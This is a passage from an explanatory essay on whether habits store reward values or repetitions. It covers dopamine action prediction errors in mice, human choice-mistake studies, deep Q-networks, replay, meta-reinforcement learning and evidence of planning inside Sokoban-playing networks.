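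This difference affects how a person can break a habit. The Brown Daily Herald's *study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019) explains that if habits store values, relearning the value of the outcome should be enough to change them. If habits store repetitions, the person has to repeatedly do something else in the same situation.

Both theories predict that a rat will ignore outcome devaluation, since making the rat ill changes neither Q(press) nor H(press). But H alone can't explain why rats eventually stop pressing in extinction, because each unrewarded press would make the next one more likely.

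Repetition alone also can't explain how an animal finds a good action. If a rat with two levers happens to press the left one, H is higher for the left lever from then on, even if pressing it earned nothing. The model therefore includes a goal-directed process that chooses actions for their outcomes. If this process picks the better of two levers 80 per cent of the time, H settles near 0.8 for that lever and near 0.2 for the other. The rat then forms a habit of pressing the better lever, even though H doesn't record reward.

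In simulations, Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig's model reproduced insensitivity to devaluation and the effect of reward schedules on how fast habits form. It also reproduced insensitivity to contingency degradation, which Q-learning predicts only if it stores no value for waiting. The model also explained *perseveration*, the tendency to repeat a choice whatever its outcome, which is common in experiments where people or animals choose repeatedly. Researchers already knew of all these effects, so the simulations show only that habits could work without values.

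A habit formed by repetition can influence a choice without determining it. In the model from *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, past choices give the habitual option a head start, and the animal's current goals then shift the decision toward one option or another until one wins. The model also reproduced the results of devaluation experiments, including those with two available actions.

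### A dopamine signal for unexpected actions

A value-free habit needs its own teaching signal. In the rule for H, this signal is the *action prediction error*, 1 − H(taken), which is the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly that action was predicted in that situation. The error is large when the action is unusual and shrinks as the action becomes routine, regardless of reward.

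Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) reported in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* that dopamine carries an action prediction error in mice. The thirsty mice started each trial by poking their noses into a central port, which triggered a half-second burst of overlapping tones. Water was available at a port on one side if the tones were mostly low, and on the other side if they were mostly high.

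The researchers focused on the tail of the striatum, its rear end, which receives dopamine from neurons that respond to movement. When they silenced this region with a drug in well-trained mice, the mice performed worse. Silencing the dorsomedial striatum, which lesion studies link to goal-directed action, had no such effect. Mice learned more slowly and never became as accurate if the researchers had destroyed the tail of the striatum before training or killed the dopamine neurons that supply it. According to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Scientists discover new way the brain learns* (2025), mice without this region kept up with the others until about 60 to 70 per cent of their choices were correct, then fell behind.

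A fluorescent sensor showed that dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when a mouse turned towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain. Dopamine there hardly responded to water, while dopamine in the lower striatum responded strongly. The response to turning also appeared when the researchers left out the sound, and when mice were just exploring an open box.

These results would fit a signal that simply accompanies movement, but an action prediction error should also fall as the mouse learns which way it will turn after each sound. Greenstreet and colleagues usually used a learning rate of 0.01 in their simulations. At that rate, the error for a mouse that always made the same turn after a sound would fall from 1 to 0.37 after 100 trials and to 0.13 after 200. Dopamine in the tail did decline with training, and changes in the speed and angle of the turns did not account for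 the decline. The dopamine signal was also smaller when the mouse had made the same turn after the same sound on the previous trial.

The researchers then replaced one of the familiar sounds with white noise. The mice had to make the same turn as before, but they had never made it after this sound, so the error should have risen again. Dopamine in the tail did increase at the turn. In the lower striatum, the response to the new sound was smaller than to the old one, as expected of a reward prediction error, since the mice had not yet learned that the noise predicted water. White noise did not change dopamine in the tail when mice heard it in an open box, so the increase was not a reaction to a strange sound.

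Reward had no detectable effect on the signal. Dopamine in the tail did not change significantly when the mice unexpectedly received three times the usual amount of water, or none. It also did not change when one port began to give more water than the other, although this affected dopamine in the lower striatum.

To test whether the dopamine signal drives learning, Greenstreet and colleagues used light to release dopamine in the tail of the striatum on one side of the brain, on trials where the correct response to the sound was a turn to the opposite side. Over the session, the mice became more likely to choose that side. They were no more likely to do so on stimulated trials than on others, so the dopamine seems to have changed what they learned rather than directly triggering the movement. Stimulation at the time of the outcome had no effect, and mice neither sought nor avoided a place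 where they received stimulation. When mice could choose freely between ports, they came to prefer a port paired with dopamine release in the lower striatum, but not one paired with release in the tail.

The natural signal had a similar influence. In four mice whose choices the researchers analysed, a larger response in the tail made the mouse more likely to repeat its choice on the next trial. In another analysis, the next movement also followed a path closer to that of the previous one after a larger response.

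Greenstreet and colleagues built a model with two controllers, one that learns from reward prediction errors and one that learns from action prediction errors. The second controller failed on its own because it kept repeating its initial random mixture of left and right turns. The first could learn the task alone, but the two together learned faster. Once the reward-based controller began to favour the correct side, the other strengthened that preference by copying it.

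The model also explains how control could pass from the reward-based controller to its copy without an arbiter. If the reward-based controller's preferences fade once rewards are no longer surprising, the copy then determines what the animal does. To test this, the researchers briefly silenced neurons in the tail of the striatum at different stages of training. Silencing had no significant effect early on, but its effect grew steadily once the mice were choosing correctly more than about 65 per cent of the time.

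### From a movement signal to a habit

Greenstreet and colleagues did not test whether their mice would still go to the port if they no longer wanted water. By the usual criterion, the experiment showed how mice learn a stable response to a sound, but not that the response was a habit. In May 2025 the group's institute, the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, announced that the researchers were testing whether habits need the action prediction error. A direct test would block the signal during long training and then devalue the outcome. If the signal builds habits, mice without it should stay goal-directed, as rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum do.

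Another gap in the argument is that experiments have tied lever-pressing habits to the dorsolateral striatum, not the tail. When Greenstreet and colleagues recorded in the rear part of the dorsolateral striatum, just in front of the tail, they found responses to reward. They argue that the dorsolateral striatum may receive both kinds of error, because other laboratories have found dopamine signals there when mice start a movement, even without rewards, and the size of these signals depends on how predictable the movement is.

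Nathaniel Daw, who helped propose the cached-value theory of habit, points out in The Transmitter's *Some dopamine neurons signal default behaviors to reinforce habits* that the experiment lacks a counterpart to the dip in dopamine that occurs when an expected reward doesn't arrive. An action prediction error should likewise be negative when a mouse withholds a predicted action. Marcus Stephenson-Jones, who led the research, replies that withholding a movement often involves tensing muscles, which might itself produce a positive error.

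Greenstreet and colleagues never saw dopamine in the tail of the striatum fall below its usual level when a mouse acted, so their model strengthens the action taken and leaves the others unchanged. In the lever example, five bouts of grooming would strengthen grooming without weakening the habit of pressing. Under this model, a person who replaced a bad habit would still have the old one, which might return if the new one failed.

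Other researchers have proposed that the signal is instead an error in predicting danger, because they found that dopamine in the tail responds to threats such as puffs of air and loud noises. Greenstreet and colleagues also found responses to threat in their own mice. They think two groups of neurons may supply the tail, one for threat and one for movement, and they note that mice did not avoid places where they received the stimulation.

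Greenstreet and colleagues suggest that reward prediction errors drive goal-directed learning while action prediction errors drive habits. But the reward-based controller in their model is also model-free, so, like the habit controller, it would not respond to devaluation before new experience. To explain why lightly trained animals do respond, the model would need a third component that predicts the outcomes of actions.

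Research on other circuits also suggests that a single number for habit strength is too simple. Kyoto University's *Unraveling the mysteries of habit formation* (2026) describes a method that made goal-directed behaviour habitual in mice with four more days of training. A pathway between two areas of the cortex weakened as behaviour became habitual. Another, from the lateral orbitofrontal cortex to the central striatum, determined how much each mouse performed the habit. Manipulating these pathways could promote the habit or change how much the mice performed it. In some mice, the response became habitual while its frequency fell. This is hard to explain in a model with only H, because the strength that makes a response habitual also determines how often the animal makes it.

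### Mistakes that people repeat

Reward usually follows the actions that people choose most, so it is hard to tell whether they repeat an action because it was rewarded or just because they did it before. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, distinguished these explanations by looking at mistakes. She analysed seven datasets with 594 people, including children as young as eight and 49 patients with schizophrenia.

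In six of the datasets, people saw pictures one at a time and had to learn which of three keys was correct for each. The feedback was always truthful, and the correct keys did not change within a block. Each block had two to six pictures, and each picture appeared 10 to 15 times. With two pictures, people could keep the answers in working memory, which holds a few items for a short time, and they answered almost perfectly after a few attempts. With six, they improved gradually, as a Q-learner would. Researchers had therefore assumed that reinforcement learning takes over when working memory is full.

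If so, people should become less likely to press a wrong key each time they learn that it is wrong. Suppose keys A and C are both wrong, and a person has pressed A twice but never C. A reward learner with a learning rate of 0.1 and starting values of 1/3 would lower the value of A from 0.33 to 0.30 and then 0.27. C would still be at 0.33, so C should be the more likely mistake next time. A habit process that strengthens whatever the person does would instead raise A to 0.40 and then 0.46, making A the more likely mistake.

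For every mistake, Collins therefore checked whether the person had previously made it more or less often than the other possible mistake. People mostly avoided their earlier mistakes when a block had few pictures. This avoidance disappeared with six pictures in four of the five datasets that had blocks of that size. Late in learning, in the largest blocks of two datasets, people tended to repeat the mistake they had already made more often.

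Mixtures of working memory and reinforcement learning could not reproduce this pattern. Working memory still has some influence when there are six pictures, and it makes people less likely to repeat recent mistakes. To cancel this influence, the slower process has to make people more likely to repeat them. A reward learner that ignores negative feedback would not be enough, because ignoring it would only stop the learner from learning to avoid mistakes.

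The best model combined working memory with a habit process that strengthens the chosen key, whether it is right or wrong, and leaves the others unchanged. This model was also the best in the seventh dataset, in which feedback was sometimes misleading and people had more reason to average over many outcomes.

The habit process in the best model is partly sensitive to outcomes. Pressing a key strengthens it whether the answer is right or wrong, but the increase can be smaller after a wrong answer. If it is, correct keys gain strength faster than wrong keys pressed equally often. Reward could then affect how fast a habit forms, even though the habit contains no estimate of reward.

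Collins also tried a model that combined working memory, habit and reinforcement learning. It reproduced the pattern of mistakes but fit no better than the model without reinforcement learning, so these data neither support reinforcement learning nor rule it out. She acknowledges that other forms of reinforcement learning might explain the mistakes. In earlier studies that tested people some time after learning, when working memory could no longer help, their choices were also in line with standard reinforcement learning.

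Two studies of other tasks support a role for repetition. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* found that people tended to repeat series of actions regardless of past reward, and that goals influenced their choices less as they repeated the actions. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, modelling suggested that people learned habitual sequences only by repeating them, and that a sequence became stronger the more often they performed it. Performing the habitual sequence helped people respond when it matched what their goal required.

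### How repetition can pass for reinforcement learning

A habit process that ignores whether actions succeed can still look like reinforcement learning, which may be why researchers mistook it for that for so long. Collins simulated a choice between two options that were rewarded with different probabilities. On its own, the habit process chose at random, however large the difference. She then added a simple working memory that stored only the last result of each option. Even with only half the influence on choices, working memory led the simulated person to choose the better option more often. The habit process copied this preference, and so came to favour the better option much as a reward learner would.

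When a task has only two options, there is only one wrong choice, so an experimenter can't see whether someone prefers one mistake over another. In Collins's task, the experimenter can see this because each picture has two wrong keys. Many experiments on reinforcement learning have only two options, and a good fit to Q-learning in such a task is weak evidence that people store values. Perseveration can also distort the results, because someone who tends to repeat every choice will seem to learn more from successes than from failures, even if they do not.

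In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) started without a theory of their own. They had a language model write and repeatedly revise short programs to predict choices in five datasets from people, monkeys, rats and flies. They kept the programs that predicted best and then had the model simplify them.

In the human task, people repeatedly chose among four keys and won between 1 and 100 points each time. The programs appeared to update the value of the chosen key gradually, as Q-learning does, but Kasenberg and colleagues found that the gradual update could be replaced with a simpler rule in which the latest reward overwrites the old value. Suppose a key gives 80 points and then 40. A Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.5 and a starting value of 80 would end with a value of 60, while the simpler rule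 gives 40. The simpler rule resembles working memory more than reinforcement learning, which agrees with the first half of Collins's model.

The programs also moved the values of the other keys towards the average of recent rewards. A high reward a few rounds ago therefore raises the values of the other keys but no longer affects the value of the chosen one. People should therefore tend to repeat a choice after a high latest reward, but be more likely to switch if earlier rewards were high. Kasenberg and colleagues checked the data and found this pattern. Standard reinforcement learning predicts the opposite effect for the earlier rewards.

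The data fit the second half of Collins's model less well. In two of the programs, the tendency to repeat a key dropped to zero as soon as the person chose another. Under the rule for H, a single different choice after fifty repetitions would lower the strength only from 0.995 to 0.895, and a longer run would always make the person more likely to return. But beyond a certain length, people were less likely to return to a key after a longer run. A slowly built habit therefore does not explain why these people repeated their choices.

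An experiment on sorting colours supports the same conclusion. As Melnikoff and colleagues describe it, people's most recent response to a stimulus predicted their next response better than how often they had responded that way before. They doubt that recency explains ordinary habits, because habit experiments usually hold it constant while varying the amount of practice. But the result suggests that some of the perseveration in short tasks comes from recent memory, and that researchers shouldn't count all of it as habit.

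The animal data gave mixed support to the cached-value theory. Kasenberg and colleagues could usually remove the model-free values from programs that predicted rats' choices in a two-step task, with little or no loss of accuracy. But the programs for fruit flies did learn from reward prediction errors, at a rate that changed over time. The researchers warn that a program can predict choices well without describing what happens in the brain, so these are hypotheses for new experiments to test.

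### Why store a copy of one's own behaviour?

In *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024) offer a reason for a brain to have a system that only copies what it already does. The minimum description length principle, which comes from the study of data compression, holds that the best description of some data is the one with the shortest total length, counting both the description and the list of exceptions to it. For example, someone who takes the same road to work on most days could describe their week as "the usual road, except on Tuesday".

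Moskovitz and colleagues applied this to an agent with two policies. A control policy, π, chooses the agent's actions, and a simpler default policy, π₀, summarises them. Training maximises

reward − λ [ L(π₀) + L(π | π₀) ]

where L(π₀) is the length of the default's description, L(π | π₀) is the extra length needed to describe how the control policy departs from it, and λ sets how much brevity matters. The reward depends only on the control policy's actions. The default learns to predict these actions as simply as it can, and the control policy pays a penalty for departing from it. The default is therefore value-free in the same sense as H, although it can apply the same response to many situations instead of keeping a separate count for each.

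In one simulation, the agent had to go to whichever of two places a cue indicated, and the cue indicated one place more often than the other. The full agent could reach both, but when Moskovitz and colleagues removed the control policy, the default policy ignored the cue and always went to the more common place. People with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, an area above the eyes, make a similar mistake when they set off for a new destination and end up somewhere familiar.

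Another simulation used the Stroop task, in which people see a colour word printed in ink of another colour and have to either read the word or name the ink colour. The agent practised reading more often than naming, and its default policy learned to respond to the word even when the task was to name the ink colour. The control policy had to override that response, which people also do with some effort.

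Simulated agents with a compressed default learned new tasks of a familiar kind faster than agents without one, because they could start from what had worked in similar tasks. Faster learning is a reason for a brain to have value-free habits. But the simulations mostly reproduce broad patterns that psychologists already knew, and they do not show that the default in an animal's brain learns from actions rather than rewards.

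### What reward may still contribute

Even if habits contain no values, reward may be needed to build them. In Greenstreet and colleagues' model, a reward-based controller has to find the correct turn before the other controller can copy it. Nebe and colleagues accept that model-free learning may help habits develop, but argue that it doesn't capture habits' independence from outcomes. Their example is a dog that gets a treat whenever it obeys. Model-free learning explains why the dog comes to obey more often, but a response that depends on the value of treats is not yet a habit in their sense.

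If habits come from repetition, the Q-learning in Leibo and colleagues' agents resembles the process that selects the actions which later become habits, because a deep Q-network does not strengthen an action merely by taking it. To keep cooperating simply because it had done so many times, an agent would also need something like H.

Reward may also affect how quickly repetition turns into habit. Melnikoff and colleagues note that many supporters of the stimulus-response view already accept this. They describe research in which people reported that everyday behaviours were more automatic when they had repeated them more often, in stable surroundings, and found them more rewarding. Reward mattered most for complex behaviour. We can't tell from these self-reports whether reward is stored in the habit or only speeds up its formation. People may also repeat rewarding behaviours more often.

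The human experiments are also short. Collins's participants saw each picture at most 15 times, whereas experimenters overtrain rats across many sessions. Collins calls her slow process "habit-like", but nobody devalued the outcome to test whether the learned responses would persist. The process might be an early stage of the one that controls an overtrained rat, or a different one that follows a similar rule. She doubts that her task simply switched off reinforcement learning, because researchers usually think it runs in the background without our control.

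An experiment with overtrained rats could separate the two theories more directly. The rats would press two levers equally often for the same food, but one lever would give more food per press. This training might produce habits, since Holland's rats formed them when two levers earned the same food. If the experimenters then devalued the food and tested the rats without giving them any, cached values would still favour the lever that had given more, whereas habit strengths would be the same for both levers. Larger rewards might make one habit form faster, so the training would have to last until both habits reached their maximum strength.

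There may also be several kinds of habit. Melnikoff and colleagues doubt that one type of memory and one process explain all habits, and Morris and Cushman expect habits to include both model-free learning and practised sequences of actions. Repetition could also contribute, and how much might differ between species and tasks, as the programs for people and flies suggest. But a theory with enough components can fit almost any result, so each component needs evidence that the others can't explain. The mistakes of Collins's participants provide such evidence for repetition, while adding reinforcement learning to her model did not improve its fit.

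## What a deep network adds to Q-learning: replay, generalisation and planning

The Q-learner in the lever examples keeps its values in a table, where changing one entry doesn't affect the others. Leibo and colleagues' agents used a neural network instead. When a network learns about one situation, its values for similar-looking situations change too. Some networks can also do a form of planning at the moment of choice, which a table can't.

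### How a deep Q-network learns

Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind first presented the deep Q-network in 2013. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), they trained an improved version on 49 Atari video games. Its input was the last four screens of the game, which together showed which way things were moving. Layers of simple units turned these pixels into an estimate of Q(s,a) for each possible action. Like Leibo and colleagues' agents, the program usually chose the action with the highest estimated value.

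After each move, the program recorded the screens before it, the action, the reward and the screens after it. To learn, it drew 32 of these records at random from the latest million. For each one, it computed a target, r + γ max Q(s′,a′), and adjusted the network's weights (the strengths of the connections between units) to move the estimated value of the recorded action a little closer to the target.

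The random draw is called *experience replay*. Consecutive screens are nearly identical, so a network that learned only from the latest ones would keep adjusting to one part of the game and lose what it had learned about the rest. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, performance got much worse without replay.

Similar screens cause another problem. When the network raises the value of one screen, it tends to raise the value of the next one too, which raises the target for the first. Mnih and colleagues therefore computed the targets with an older copy of the network, which they replaced only once every 10,000 updates. They introduced this *target network* to stabilise learning and did not propose it as a hypothesis about brains.

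### Replay in animals

Replay has a counterpart in animals. When a rat pauses in a maze, cells in its hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, often fire in sequences that trace paths through the maze. Researchers usually link this to planning. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* describes an artificial agent that could simulate a series of moves before making one. Replay in rats resembled these simulations in its structure and in how it related to what the rats did next.

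Human replay seems to serve both planning and memory preservation. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, replay before a choice was stronger when planning was more useful. After people saw the outcome, they replayed paths from a different environment, and this replay was stronger the less they had experienced that environment recently. This second kind appears to protect old memories from new ones, so it is closer to the replay in a deep Q-network.

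Replaying old memories can also achieve some of what planning does. In the earlier lever example, the value of pressing could not fall until the rat pressed again. If illness has lowered Q(take) to −1 and the learner replays an old record in which a press produced a pellet, the target for pressing is 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9. With a learning rate of 0.1, Q(press) then falls from 0.9 to 0.72 without a new press, and it drops below zero on the seventh replay. A Q-learner that replayed the right memories would pass the devaluation test, because its records of what followed each press would take the place of a model.

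A deep Q-network instead draws its memories at random, and each one contains the reward as it was at the time. If the store holds 1,000 memories of good pellets and 10 of bad ones, Q(take) will settle near the average reward, (1,000 − 10) / 1,010 = 0.98, and Q(press) near 0.88, so the old memories would keep the rat pressing.

The amount of training differs too. Mnih and colleagues' network had the equivalent of about 38 days of play on each game, whereas rats can form a habit within twenty sessions. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) wrote in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, DeepMind's announcement of some later work, that AI needed thousands of hours to master games whose basics people usually grasp in minutes. Comparing the network with a rat is not quite fair to Q-learning, because the network started with random weights and had to learn to make sense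 of the screen, while a rat can already see the lever. We can therefore infer little about how fast an animal's habits should form from the number of steps a deep Q-network needs.

### Passing a devaluation test without planning

A network can also pass a devaluation test without replay if its input indicates that the outcome has lost its value. Suppose the input includes a hunger reading from 0 (full) to 1 (very hungry), and a pellet's value equals the reading. The rat trains at readings of 1 and 0.5, and the learned value of pressing the lever settles at 0.9 and 0.45 respectively. The experimenter then feeds the rat until its reading is 0.1 and returns it to the lever, which no longer delivers anything.

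A table would have no entry for this level of hunger. A network that has learned the linear relation between hunger and value would give pressing a value of 0.09, and a rat with a higher-valued alternative would stop pressing at once. Yet the network has learned only that pressing is valuable when the hunger reading is high, and it does not predict that a press produces a pellet.

A network given a single hunger reading would press the lever less when the rat was full, whichever food it had eaten. Real rats press less after filling up on the food the lever earns than after filling up on another food. A network could learn this distinction too if it had a separate reading for each food and those readings varied during training. If an animal has often performed an action both hungry and full, doing it less when full is therefore weak evidence of planning.

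Illness is a better test. Adams and Dickinson's rats had no aversion to the pellets while they were learning to press, so they could not have learned then that pressing isn't worthwhile when the pellets are disgusting. When the lever came back, it looked as it always had. If a network has no memory and its weights no longer change, the same input always produces the same values, whatever computation happens in between, so it must go on pressing and fail the test.

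A rat keeps learning and has a memory. To test an artificial agent fairly, an experimenter has to let it keep learning after the illness or give it a memory that lets the bad experience affect whether it presses the lever.

### A fast learner inside a slow one

A *recurrent* network has a memory because part of its internal activity feeds back into it at the next step, so the same screen can lead to different choices depending on what happened before. If such a network trains on many related tasks, it can learn how to learn, which researchers call *meta-reinforcement learning*.

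The research article behind DeepMind's announcement, by Wang et al. (2018), including Leibo, shows how this works. At each step the network received its last action and reward along with the current observation. In one task it chose repeatedly between two options whose unknown chances of reward changed from one episode to the next. A model-free algorithm slowly adjusted the network's weights over many episodes. The researchers then fixed the weights and gave the network new problems. It tried both options and gradually settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard algorithms designed for such problems.

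Since the weights could not change, this learning must have taken place in the network's activity. It also followed a different rule from the training algorithm's. In a task where the chances of reward shifted, the network adapted faster when they shifted more often, and its effective learning rate was orders of magnitude higher than the 0.00005 used in training.

Wang and colleagues then trained the network on the two-step task, in which a planner and a simple model-free learner react differently to a reward after a rare transition. With its weights fixed, the network showed the planner's pattern in all eight training runs. In the one network they examined in more detail, its prediction errors closely matched those of a model-based algorithm and were unrelated to those of a model-free one.

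*Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) had already reported this pattern, with the qualification that it reflected model-based control "if interpreted following standard practice in neuroscience". The qualification matters because an agent can produce the planner's pattern without planning.

Suppose one of the two screens pays 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and they occasionally swap. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* describes networks trained on a version like this. A player who has no idea which screen is currently the rich one wins a coin on the green screen. The probability that green is rich rises to

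0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

The player now only needs a stored rule, such as "when green is rich, choose B". After a rare transition and a reward, this player switches as a planner would, but without working out where B leads at the time of choice. The estimate of which screen is rich has the same function as the hunger reading, except that the network has to infer it from recent events.

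Ji-An and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, compared the choices of trained recurrent networks with strategies such as model-based planning and tracking a hidden state. Both of these fitted well overall, but only hidden-state tracking matched the networks' choice probabilities from trial to trial, and further training brought the networks closer to it. So Wang and colleagues' result shows that model-free training can produce behaviour sensitive to a task's structure, but it is weaker evidence that the network deliberates.

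The model-free pattern is just as ambiguous. According to *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks*, Moskovitz and colleagues used an agent with a control policy and a simpler default policy, and it produced both patterns on the two-step task. The control policy looked model-based and the default looked model-free, even though this kind of default does not learn from reward.

Animals may use the hidden-state strategy too. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* reports that, after a reward, animals favoured the action that usually led to the place where they had received it. Activating or silencing their dopamine neurons at the outcome did not affect their next choice, although the same manipulations worked in other tests. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that each dopamine burst updates a cached value which then guides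 the next choice. It fits better with Wang and colleagues' proposal that dopamine slowly trains a network whose own activity handles learning from trial to trial.

More direct support comes from *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*. Mice practised a task in which the better option kept changing, and over many sessions they got better at adjusting. This improvement depended on changes in the connections between neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex. Expert mice could adjust from trial to trial without changes in these connections, much as Wang and colleagues' network could learn with fixed weights.

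None of Wang and colleagues' six simulations involved outcome devaluation. In principle, a recurrent network could learn to pass a devaluation test if foods often went bad during its training, because it could learn to avoid the lever that produces a food after a bad meal of that food. Passing the test would again not show whether the network predicted the food or followed a stored rule.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

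Researchers have to look inside a network to find out what it computes when it chooses an action. They have done this most thoroughly with networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained several kinds of network to play Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning. The best network had three recurrent layers arranged as a grid that matched the board, and ran through them three times before each move. It had no built-in model or search procedure. After a billion training steps, it solved 99 per cent of new puzzles, compared with 84 per cent for an agent with a built-in model of the game.

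Guez and colleagues argued that the network planned because it behaved like a planner, though they did not look for plans inside it. It handled unfamiliar puzzles and coped with up to seven boxes after training with four. It also solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty puzzles when the researchers gave it extra time to compute by making it stand still for up to ten steps at the start. A simpler recurrent network, without the grid, didn't benefit from the extra steps.

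Such behaviour could still come from a large collection of good rules of thumb. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to read plans from the activity of a network with this design. They trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of their inputs, to predict two things about each square of the board: whether the player would later step onto it and from which direction, and whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. The probes were far more accurate when given the network's activity at a square than when given the contents of the board there. Together, the predictions for all squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

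A probe might pick up information that the network never uses. To rule this out, Bush and colleagues built 200 puzzles with a short and a long route for the player, and another 200 with the same choice for a box. Without intervention, the network took the short route. The researchers then altered its activity so that it represented the squares of the short route as ones it would never use, and the start of the long route as the way to go. They counted the intervention as a success if the network solved the puzzle by the long route. As a control, they made changes of similar size in random directions.

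| Change to the network's activity | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Player's route, random directions | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Box's route | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Box's route, random directions | 32% | 31% | 4% |

So the represented routes help determine what the network does. They became more accurate when Bush and colleagues made the network stand still for five steps before acting. During training, the network began to benefit from such pauses only once the probes could decode its routes well.

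Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on standard puzzles that demand long foresight. Their probe predicted over 90 per cent of box movements 50 steps ahead. Changing the represented direction of a box changed its actual direction in 49 per cent of cases on average, and in 82 per cent when they required success with only one of the directions that did not immediately ruin the puzzle. Changing the player's represented route worked only 7 per cent of the time, less often than in Bush's simpler puzzles. The network seems to plan mainly where the boxes will go.

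Taufeeque and colleagues also explained why extra time helps. Six idle steps at the start raised the success rate by 4.7 percentage points, largely by preventing an early push that blocked the solution. Without the idle steps, the network sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at other times, and adding the idle steps removed about three-quarters of the early circles. The circling evidently gives the network more rounds of computation before it makes a push it can't undo.

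The two groups disagree about whether the network compares alternative plans. Bush and colleagues show cases where it drops a route that turns out to be blocked, or reassigns a box to another target, and interpret this as evaluation. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a stored value for each candidate plan and for several complete plans held at once, and found neither. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network uses rules of thumb to improve one plan and does not search among many.

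*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same laboratory, partly works out the network's planning algorithm from its weights. Some weights encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a model of the game. The network uses them to extend routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and it lowers the activity for a route where it meets an obstacle. This is deliberation in the sense that the network uses predicted consequences when it chooses, even if it never compares two finished plans. The algorithm that trained the network was nevertheless model-free.

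A frozen Sokoban network would still fail a devaluation test. If finishing a puzzle began to earn a penalty and nothing on the screen showed it, the network would keep planning routes to the targets. In the hunger example, by contrast, a network passes the test without planning. The devaluation test therefore does not reliably show whether an artificial agent deliberates.

### What an agent with many goals must know

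Sokoban has one goal, but *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) deals with agents that can pursue many. It proved that an agent which can pursue enough different goals must have learned a model of its surroundings, however it was trained. The agent receives a goal along with its observations. A goal can have several stages, such as reaching one place and then another. The largest number of stages the agent can handle is *n*, and the failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, its probability of achieving each goal is at least 90 per cent of the best possible agent's.

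The proof works by offering the agent choices between goals. Suppose an action leads to a certain result 70 per cent of the time, and the agent may either get that result more than *k* times in ten tries or get it at most *k* times. A competent agent goes for "more than *k*" when *k* is 6 and "at most *k*" when *k* is 7. The point at which it switches reveals that the probability is close to 0.7. By repeating this for every action and result, an observer can reconstruct the whole model from the agent's choices. The error in each estimated probability is at most

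√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where *P* is the true probability. With *P* at 0.7 and δ at 0.1, the error is at most 0.34 for goals of five stages, 0.10 for fifty and 0.03 for five hundred.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and that the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents that failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's main assumption. They still recovered fairly accurate models when the agents did well on average. They also proved that an agent that optimises only for the immediate result of its next action need not have learned any model.

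This limits how far the trick with the hunger reading can go. A reading for each food is in effect a goal, and a network can handle a few such goals by storing a value for each. But a network that handles a wide range of long tasks well must contain information about what its actions lead to, even if its training rule doesn't explicitly require any.

The agent need not use this information to plan, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. For example, it could choose actions from an enormous table that lists the right one for every history and every goal. An observer could extract an accurate model from the table, but the agent would only look up entries. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent trained for a single purpose, such as collecting apples, because nobody can give it other goals and watch what it chooses.

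### Which networks could deliberate

"Model-free" describes the rule used to train an agent, so an agent trained this way can still deliberate when it chooses. The rule shapes the computation behind those choices only by rewarding whatever works, and in Sokoban planning is what works. Bush and colleagues compare this to DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained mainly by reinforcement learning, which writes out its reasoning and sometimes stops to correct it.

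Training of this kind can also teach an agent when to deliberate. In 2026, *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* described a recurrent network that could take "mental" actions, such as recalling a memory or simulating a future move, before it acted. Each mental action provided information but reduced the network's reward, so the network had to learn when thinking was worth the loss. A separate module supplied the memories and simulations, so the network learned to use a planner but did not learn to build one.

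Whether a network can plan depends partly on how many steps of computation it can perform before it acts. The Sokoban network performs nine layers' worth of processing per move and carries unfinished plans over to the next. Memory isn't strictly necessary, since both Bush and Taufeeque found signs of planning in a deep network without recurrence, which has to do all its computation in a single pass. Guez's simpler recurrent network showed that memory isn't enough on its own. The task also matters, because training is less likely to produce a planner when the agent can win with a fixed set of reactions.

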